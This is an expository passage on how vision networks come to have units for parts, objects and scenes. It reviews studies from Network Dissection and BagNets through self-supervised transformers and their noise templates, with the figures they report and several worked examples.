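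### Parts and objects in successive layers

If a network recognizes scenes by combining objects, it might also recognize objects by combining parts, in which case part units should appear in earlier layers than object units. Bau and colleagues compared the layers of their VGG-16 scene network and found the most kinds of object parts in conv5_1 and the most kinds of objects two layers later, in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. Units in conv5_1 matched 25 kinds of parts and 28 kinds of objects, while units in conv5_3 matched 22 kinds of parts and 51 kinds of objects.

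The fall from 25 to 22 is too small to mean much. The rise in objects is clearer, but wider receptive fields could explain it more simply, because they can match larger things. Each of the two layers in between widens the theoretical receptive field by 32 pixels, taking it from 132 to 196 pixels. The order of the layers is compatible with building objects from parts, but showing that this happens would require following the weights from a wheel unit and a window unit to a car unit. Newer designs have a similar order. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) cites work in which Dorszewski and colleagues labelled neurons throughout vision transformers and found edges and colours in early layers and object parts and categories in later ones.

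A network can learn part units without being trained to classify. Bau and colleagues also examined a network that learned to generate pictures of kitchens without any labels. One of its middle layers had 41 units for object parts and 19 for whole objects.

### Detecting parts without composing them

The claim that a network detects parts is weaker than the claim that it composes them. A network detects the parts of a bicycle if some of its units respond to wheels, handlebars and saddles. It composes them if its classification also depends on how they fit together, with two wheels in line and a frame between them. *SynDaCaTE* (2025), a set of artificial test images, makes this distinction precise. Each part has a class, such as "wheel", and a pose (its position, size and rotation). Inferring the parts from an image and inferring the wholes from the parts are separate tasks.

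Detecting objects might be nearly enough to classify scenes, because a simple tally of objects could identify many of them. Suppose each bed adds 3 points to the score for "bedroom", each lamp adds 1, and each sink subtracts 2. A photograph with a bed and two lamps scores 5, wherever they are. It would still score 5 with the bed on the ceiling, but no such room appears in training, so this flaw causes no errors there. The loose layout of scenes made them a good place to look for object units, but it also means that training on scenes does little to make a network learn the layout.

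Places-CNN could have learned how objects are arranged in a scene. Its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each of the 36 positions of every pool5 unit, so it can treat a bed under a window differently from a bed above one. Zhou and colleagues deleted objects from photographs but did not move them, so their experiments don't show whether the network does this.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how far a network can get with a tally. They started with ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which stops the receptive fields from growing. In the resulting network, called a BagNet, each top-layer activation depends on a patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels square. A linear classifier scores every patch for every category, and the score for the picture is the average:

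S(c) = (1/P) · Σ w(c) · φ(xₚ), summed over the P patches

Here φ(xₚ) is the list of 2,048 features of patch p and w(c) the weights for category c. The patches overlap, so the network can use the arrangement of details within 33 pixels, but not the arrangement of details further apart.

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture's area, the BagNet ranked the correct ImageNet category in its top five for 87.6% of photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, about as often as AlexNet. A network with no information about the overall shape of objects can therefore name them about as well as the networks of 2014 did. Brendel and Bethge did not test scenes, where adding up evidence from separate patches should lower accuracy even less.

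The most informative patches were often not parts of the object. The BagNets recognised a fish called the tench partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding one. So even when a network learns useful local evidence, that evidence may not be part of the object it is classifying.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks use a tally by hiding patches of a picture, first one at a time and then together. In a tally, if hiding a wheel lowers the score by 2 points and hiding the saddle lowers it by 1, hiding both must lower it by 3. If the score also depends on the saddle being above a wheel, the drops need not add up. In VGG-16, the drops nearly added up for patches more than 30 pixels apart. They were further from adding up in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks combine distant parts of the picture more.

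They also scrambled pictures so that textures and small details survived but overall shapes did not. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. The scrambling program matches statistics of a network's own hidden activations, which makes the test easier for a network of that kind than for a person. The method fails for ResNets, so the result may not apply to them.

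### Logical descriptions of scene units

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described units in a scene network with formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT, because a single word can be too broad or too narrow for a unit. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on 365 scene categories, and scored the formulas by IoU against photographs labelled with 1,105 concepts.

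Suppose a unit is active over an area of 100. In this invented example, each extra concept improves the match:

| Formula | Labelled area | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 40 | 0.15 |
| water OR river | 260 | 70 | 0.24 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 140 | 65 | 0.37 |

The last formula comes from the study and describes a unit that responds to water that isn't blue. Trying every formula would take too long, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. At each step, the search extends the ten best formulas with each concept in turn and keeps the ten best results, until the formulas reach a chosen length.

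The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit, as in *Network Dissection*, to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and describing it that way raised its IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. Longer formulas also separated units that had shared a name. Ten units were labelled "bed" with one-concept formulas, but by length three, 97% of the formulas each belonged to only one unit.

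Some of this improvement was bound to happen. The long formulas include all the short ones, so the best score can hardly fall, and a search through so many combinations will also fit chance patterns in the particular photographs. Mu and Andreas don't report how well the formulas fit new photographs or random mixtures of units, so it is hard to say how much of the extra 0.04 is real.

They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and 31% to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and all three have vertical rails. The labelled photographs had no concept for rails, so the formula listed things that have them. The wheel, leg and paw filter may likewise respond to a single visual pattern, even though the names seem unrelated.

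To check that the descriptions were relevant to the network's answers, Mu and Andreas altered photographs by hand. They picked a scene category, found the units with the largest weights for it, and changed the picture to activate or suppress one of them. Turning the water in a swimming hole blue changed the answer to "grotto" in this network and several other scene networks. Another unit, which contributed to "clean room", also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined.

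One would expect the pasted igloo to mislead a network that only adds up evidence, because the activation it causes raises the score for "clean room" even though an igloo makes no sense in a corridor. A ResNet's last step does add up evidence this way, since it averages each unit over all positions and takes a weighted sum. Any information about layout must therefore already be in the units' activations. However, these are a few chosen examples, and in further tests the effect depended on the size of the pasted object.

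Mu and Andreas use "compositional" in a narrower sense than the one in which a bicycle is composed of parts. Their formula "bed AND bedroom" picks out pixels that carry both labels. It does not describe how objects are arranged, such as a bed beside a lamp, and they left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for later research. The formulas show that one unit can respond to several concepts, but they can't show whether the network uses the arrangement of objects.

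La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, tested the beam search against an algorithm that is certain to find the best formula up to a given length. The beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of the units they examined in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The scores barely changed. For the ResNet units where the answers differed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. The wording changed more. For example, one beam-search formula described a unit as responding to flowers or ball pits, but not in dining rooms. No photograph showed a ball pit in a dining room, so there was no evidence for that part of the exception. Earlier, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, pointed out a larger gap in the original formulas, which describe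 only a unit's highest activations.

### Networks that do use arrangement

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, directly tested whether networks are sensitive to arrangement. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one order and a different object in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network that only tallied tiles would give the same answer for each. A network gets credit only if it names both objects correctly, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

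| Network | Both pictures correct | ImageNet accuracy (top-1) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 77.8% | 75.0% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The published scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had 72 pairs and that the mid-range scores are uncertain by about plus or minus five points. The ResNet and the label-trained transformer may therefore be equally good at this test. That transformer and SigLIP have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the gap between their scores on this test is far too large to be chance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidently a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

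Doshi and colleagues also restricted DINOv2's attention, the mechanism through which patches exchange information in a vision transformer. The score collapsed when they limited attention in the middle layers to nearby patches, but hardly changed when they blocked nearby patches and left the distant ones. The network therefore needs to relate distant regions to pass the test. Because the tiles are arbitrary squares rather than parts such as legs or trunks, the result shows sensitivity to overall shape. Doshi and colleagues say that it doesn't directly test how networks combine parts.

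*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) suggests that a network can classify birds almost as well by combining evidence from separate parts as by processing the parts together. Its classifier divides each photographed bird into six regions and processes each one without information from the others. Using a fixed, pretrained transformer, it named the correct species, out of 200, for 89.2% of the pictures, compared with 89.9% when the regions could exchange information freely. Adding a term for each pair of regions raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points overall, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of the pictures where single regions were most ambiguous.

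The parts carry almost all the information needed to tell birds apart, and their combinations add a little. Even the pair terms may not measure layout, because the classifier records positions relative to the centre of each region and apparently discards the regions' positions relative to each other. But bird species differ mainly in the colour and shape of their parts, and every picture shows a bird with its parts in the usual places. Arrangement would probably matter more in a task where the same parts formed different wholes.

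Tomczyk and colleagues also found that part detectors are hard to identify in a transformer because its features can depend on distant areas of the picture, like the "Despair" feature that Han and colleagues traced. This is a problem even in several earlier classifiers that are meant to base their answers on parts. When the researchers made one of these, PDiscoFormer, process each part in isolation, its accuracy on the same birds fell from 88.8% to 55.9%. Another, ProtoViT, fell from 82.5% to 0.7%. Retraining brought PDiscoFormer back to 85.1%, so the parts contained enough information, but the network had not originally learned to use them in isolation.

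Researchers disagree about how much part-whole structure transformers develop on their own. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found that pretrained transformers encode whether two patches belong to the same object, and that removing this signal makes them perform worse. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) argues that standard transformers never group their patches into coherent parts, and adds units that encourage such grouping. The two positions are compatible, since a network can encode that a wheel and a door belong to the same car without treating either as a part. *Light Cones For Vision* (2026) argues that networks built to separate a picture into objects have a similar limitation, because they represent a car and its wheel in the same way and do not mark the wheel as part of the car.

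Some researchers now design networks to represent a hierarchy of parts. *Modern GLOM* (2026) describes a network that assigns each pixel of a face to a part, then to the larger part that contains it, and so on through five levels. In one published example, its accuracy was 91.9% at the finest level and 98.2% at the coarsest. Because this network was designed to produce a hierarchy, its results can't show whether an ordinary scene or object network would develop one from its labels alone.

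## How much supervision the objects need

Places-CNN was trained without labels for whether a photograph contained a bed, or where the bed was. But people chose its 205 scene categories, and Zhou and colleagues say that the objects in a scene largely define its category. If 90% of bedrooms contain a bed, as in the earlier invented example, the label "bedroom" correctly indicates a bed nine times out of ten. Some labels even name an object directly. The Places categories include cliffs, and the later set of 365 includes waterfalls and fountains, so a network with a waterfall unit may have been trained on images labeled as waterfalls. "Without object supervision" is therefore a fair description of the lamp units, but a less accurate one for units that detect objects the labels may name.

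Although the scene network had no object labels, it may have had more total supervision than ImageNet-CNN, the network trained on objects. A choice among 205 equally common scene categories provides log₂ 205 ≈ 7.7 bits, so 2.4 million scene labels provide up to 18.4 million bits. ImageNet-CNN's 1.3 million labels provide about 10 bits each, or up to 13 million bits in all.

Zhou and colleagues expected networks to develop detectors only for objects that are informative for the training task, and asked which other tasks would produce detectors for different objects. Researchers have since tried tasks that need much less human labelling, or none.

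### Speech and sound instead of scene labels

Parents' speech is a looser kind of label than a scene category. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examines a network trained on video from an infant's point of view, paired with transcripts of the parents' speech. The researchers named the network's units with CLIP-Dissect and found visual concepts outside its training vocabulary. An object may therefore get a unit even if no word for it occurs in training. But CLIP-Dissect gives every unit a name, so some of the unexpected concepts could be poor matches for their units.

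Ambient sound provides labels without any words. *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2016) first described the sound-trained network that had units for people, babies and waterfalls. Its labels were 30 groups of similar soundtracks. To form them, a program summarised 3.75 seconds of sound for each video frame as 502 numbers, such as the average level of each frequency band and how closely the bands rose and fell together. Although nobody had defined the groups, they corresponded to objects. One contained fairly quiet indoor scenes with children, another crowds of people talking, and another many water scenes.

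The network chose the right group only 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for random guessing and 6.6% for always choosing the most common group. The task is hard because a barking dog is often out of the frame and a visible dog is often silent. Object units can evidently develop even when the labels are noisy and most of the network's predictions are wrong.

Unlike the crowd workers of 2014, the people who named the sound network's units first had to say whether the highlighted regions shared an object at all, so they could reject a unit instead of inventing a theme for it. One of the researchers also listened to the 30 clips that activated each unit most. For units whose object has a characteristic sound, that sound was audible in 81.2% of the clips, compared with 75.9% for similar units in the scene network, which was trained without sound. The difference is small, so the sound network's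 units seem to respond mainly to what people and waterfalls look like, not to visible signs that they are making a noise.

In the study's most informative experiment, a control, Owens and colleagues replaced the sound summaries with summaries of the visual texture in each frame, grouped the frames as before, and trained the network to predict the new groups. The frames in each group again shared common objects, but most units responded to "stuff" such as grass and water, and few responded to objects. The researchers attribute this to the network being able to calculate the texture groups directly from the pixels, without recognising anything. A soundtrack, by contrast, stays much the same when the lighting or the size of a person in the picture changes, so predicting it requires features that tolerate such changes. Object detectors therefore need both labels that coincide with objects and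 a task that is hard to solve without recognising objects.

Networks trained on other tasks without human labels gave similar results. A network trained to track patches through video often had units for grass, ground and water. A network trained to predict the relative position of two patches had many units that responded to position, including one for the upper-left corner of the picture. Owens and colleagues caution that these networks may represent objects across many units, and their procedure would not detect this.

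### Faces and cats in unlabelled video

The earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cited as a precedent used no labels of any kind. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network was an autoencoder, which turns a picture into a set of activations and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Each of its three stages learned by reducing

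loss = reconstruction error + λ · (total activity of the pooling units)

with λ = 0.1. The second term rewards the network for describing a picture with few active units. One way to do that is to have a single unit stand for a combination of features that often occur together, such as the eyes, nose and mouth of a face.

The researchers tested every unit on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces, and tried 20 thresholds per unit. They ran similar tests for human bodies and for cat faces. Always answering "no" would be right 64.8% of the time in each test:

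| | Best unit after training | Best unit with random weights | Best of 100,000 simple templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| Human bodies | 76.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Cat faces | 74.6% | 66.0% | 67.8% |

The templates were patches cut from the training pictures and compared directly with each test picture. They are a demanding baseline because the best of 100,000 could fit the test set partly by luck. The trained units still did about seven to nine percentage points better.

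Accuracy in an unbalanced test is hard to interpret, but the figures put the face unit's informedness between 0.48 and 0.72, depending on how its errors divide between missed faces and false alarms. The airplane unit in the VGG-16 scene network had an informedness of 0.71 on a different test. The face test may also have been too easy. The faces came from one collection and the other pictures from ImageNet, so a unit could gain some accuracy by responding to the style of a portrait.

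Le and colleagues also retrained the network after removing every training picture in which a program detected a face. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template. This is good evidence that the original unit had learned from faces and not just from rounded shapes. Xu and colleagues later found weak face units in an AlexNet trained without visible faces, but that network learned from 736 object categories.

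An autoencoder is not trained to tell categories apart, so a bed should be no more likely than a wall to get a unit just because it is more informative about the scene. How often a pattern occurs and how much it helps to reconstruct the image should matter instead. The three successful concepts fit this account, since people and cats are common on YouTube. But the researchers chose those concepts because they are common there, so the study shows that some objects get units without labels, but not which other objects do.

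### Trees and doors in image generators

Bau and colleagues examined generative adversarial networks to find out whether the distinctions a network needs to learn objects come from scene categories. In these networks, a generator turns a list of random numbers into a new picture resembling those in a set of photographs. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator's weights change to make that harder.

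In a generator, a lamp unit is part of the calculation that draws the lamp. It doesn't detect a lamp, because it is active before the picture exists. Researchers can therefore switch units on or off and see how the picture changes.

In a generator trained on photographs of churches, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of one layer by how well their active regions matched trees in the finished pictures. Setting the top 20 units to zero reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%, averaged over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. The 20 units were clearly involved in drawing trees, but they were not the only ones, since nearly half the tree area remained.

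The researchers also forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions. This readily added a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited the building. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The later layers must therefore combine the door signal with information about its surroundings to determine whether a door appears.

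Both experiments concern groups of units. The best evidence for a single unit comes from a model that generates pictures of kitchens. The peak activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Some pictures had large windows even though this unit was inactive, so other units can presumably produce them too.

The generators received no labels, but people had helped to sort the photographs. One training set contained only kitchens and another only church exteriors. A generator trained on a single scene category doesn't have to tell categories apart, so object units can form without that task. The sorting does affect which objects a generator can learn, because ovens are common in photographs of kitchens and rare in photographs of churches.

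### Objects that move together

Things that move together usually belong together. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, used this to derive training labels from driving videos. The procedure has three steps:

1. A program estimates the optical flow, which is how far and in what direction each pixel moves between frames.
2. Starting from one pixel, it adds neighbouring pixels whose flow is nearly the same, until it reaches a boundary. Regions of at least 100 pixels become masks, and the largest is treated as background.
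3. A network receives a single frame and learns to give pixels in the same mask similar features, and pixels in different masks different ones.

If d is the distance between the features of two pixels, the training error for the pair is

d² if both pixels lie in the same foreground mask
max(1 − d, 0)² if they lie in different masks

If d is 0.3, the error is 0.09 when both pixels lie on one car and 0.49 when one lies on the car and the other on a pedestrian, so training pushes the second pair apart. The error excludes pairs of background pixels, because the background may contain objects that the program missed.

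The masks picked out moving cars and pedestrians, and also some trees and signs. Stationary objects can get masks because, when the camera moves, a nearby sign shifts further across the picture than the buildings behind it. After training, the network could separate objects from single pictures, without motion, including objects that had no masks, such as distant cars, buildings and poles.

"Object" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2014 study. The training rule compares pixels within a picture, so it trains the network to separate two parked cars but not to recognize both as cars. The information is also spread over a list of 64 numbers for each pixel, and the evidence consists of similarities between these lists. A network could therefore separate every car from its surroundings without having a car unit.

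In an extended paper with the same title, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the training set from 48 million to 421 million frames, drawn from 7,163 hours of driving and web video. To get more masks from the same videos, they had the trained network propose candidates and kept only those whose edges matched the flow. They describe the method as free of human annotation "on the target video corpus". That qualification matters because the flow estimator was a ready-made network that had already been trained. Some hand-written rules also suit street scenes, such as requiring the background region to stretch across the picture.

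### Learning from crops of a photograph

Many current networks learn from altered copies of the same photograph. A program crops and recolours the photograph in two different ways, and the network learns to give both versions similar outputs. In one form of this training, called contrastive learning, the network also learns to give different photographs dissimilar outputs.

Networks trained this way have selective single units. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* identifies face-selective and scene-selective units in eight such ResNet-50 networks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports selective units in an AlexNet and concludes that they don't require training on categories. Like Baek and colleagues, it also found some in an AlexNet with random weights, though substantially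 fewer than in the trained one. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* also reports selectivity that arises by chance in untrained networks, in tests on nine categories including beds and chairs.

In a network trained without labels, some broad kinds of object have a fairly selective unit of their own, while others have at best a weak one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested individual dimensions of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained this way. A dimension is one number in the list that describes the picture, and the score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The best dimension for each kind of object scored 0.82 for primates, 0.78 for cats and 0.75 for furniture, but only 0.67 for dogs and for vehicles. In a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, the best dimensions scored 0.76 for dogs and 0.74 for vehicles. Combining 50 dimensions of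 DINOv2 to tell animals from other things gave a score of 0.83.

A network may also learn from the crops which objects often occur together. If one crop of a dining table shows a fork and another shows food, the network learns to give the two crops similar outputs. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) estimated that about 15% of crop pairs from ImageNet show different things. They then tested whether trained networks had similar representations for objects that often occur together in photographs, using images of the objects cut out of their backgrounds.

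The rank correlation between similarity and co-occurrence depended on the layer. These networks have a main part, the backbone, and a few extra layers, the projection head, which researchers usually discard after training. In a transformer trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the correlation was 0.09 at the end of the backbone and 0.33 in the best layer of the head. On two other sets of objects the gain was much smaller, from 0.19 to 0.22 and from 0.40 to 0.43. The backbone was better at recognising the category of a single object. Aubret and colleagues measured whole layers, so their results don't show that any unit stands for "fork" or "dining".

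This is much the same information that scene labels provide. The label "bedroom" groups photographs in which beds, lamps and pillows occur together, and crops of a bedroom photograph link those objects without a label. To test whether co-occurrence helps a network learn categories, the researchers sorted ImageNet's classes into random groups and sometimes paired photographs of two different classes from one group. Doing this for 30% of pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, but doing it more often helped less. However, they used ImageNet's labels to choose the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would gain as much from co-occurrence in unlabelled photographs.

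### Grouping patches, and the template that interferes

Transformers trained without labels also carry information about which parts of a picture form one object. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) explains that the patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. A program can therefore outline an object by grouping similar patches, at least when one object dominates the picture. This information is spread over many units. Li, Salehi and colleagues recovered it with a trained probe, a small model that predicts from two patches' features whether they belong to the same object.

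A high overall score on that test can make grouping look better than it is. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that two patches of the same object are less likely to be linked the farther apart they are, so grouping is weaker for large objects. Probes also link two separate objects of the same class more readily than objects of different classes. This fits Liang and colleagues' objection that such networks represent kinds of object better than individual objects. Not every training task without labels produces the signal, which was near chance in MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs.

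*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these networks' features contain a pattern that does not come from the picture. Pareidolia is the tendency to see something meaningful, such as a face, in a random pattern. The researchers gave the networks white noise, in which every pixel is random. Nearby patches should have had unrelated features, but the values along some directions in feature space formed smooth waves or grids across the picture. This pattern was faint in DINO but strong in DINOv2 and DINOv3. In one version of DINOv3, 2% of the directions accounted for 65% of the variation between patches of ordinary photographs.

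A strong template can hide an object from a program that groups patches by similarity. In this invented example, the numbers are squared differences between the features of two patches:

| Pair of patches | Object directions | Template directions | Total | Total with template cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts of the same dog | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| The dog and the grass beside it | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |

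The dog's head seems closer to the grass than to its own tail with the full template, but the head and tail group together when the template is reduced.

Lin and colleagues made this correction using measurements from a single noise image, then tested how often a program could draw a correct box around an object. For mid-sized versions of the networks, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 65.4% in DINOv2 and from 42.5% to 68.1% in DINOv3. Scaling down the same number of random directions didn't help, so the object information must have been in the networks before the correction. Li, Salehi and colleagues probably found it especially clear in DINOv2 because a trained probe can learn to ignore the template, which a plain comparison of patches can't do.

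Lin and colleagues traced the strong template to one training task. DINO learns only from whole crops, but its successors are also trained to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. This task favors strong default predictions about what a patch contains, and the researchers suggest that these predictions show up on noise because noise contains no evidence against them. To test this, they trained pairs of small transformers that differed only in whether the training included the patch task. The transformers trained with it kept a strong template and were worse at finding objects, though in one pair the transformer trained with it was at least as accurate at classifying photographs.
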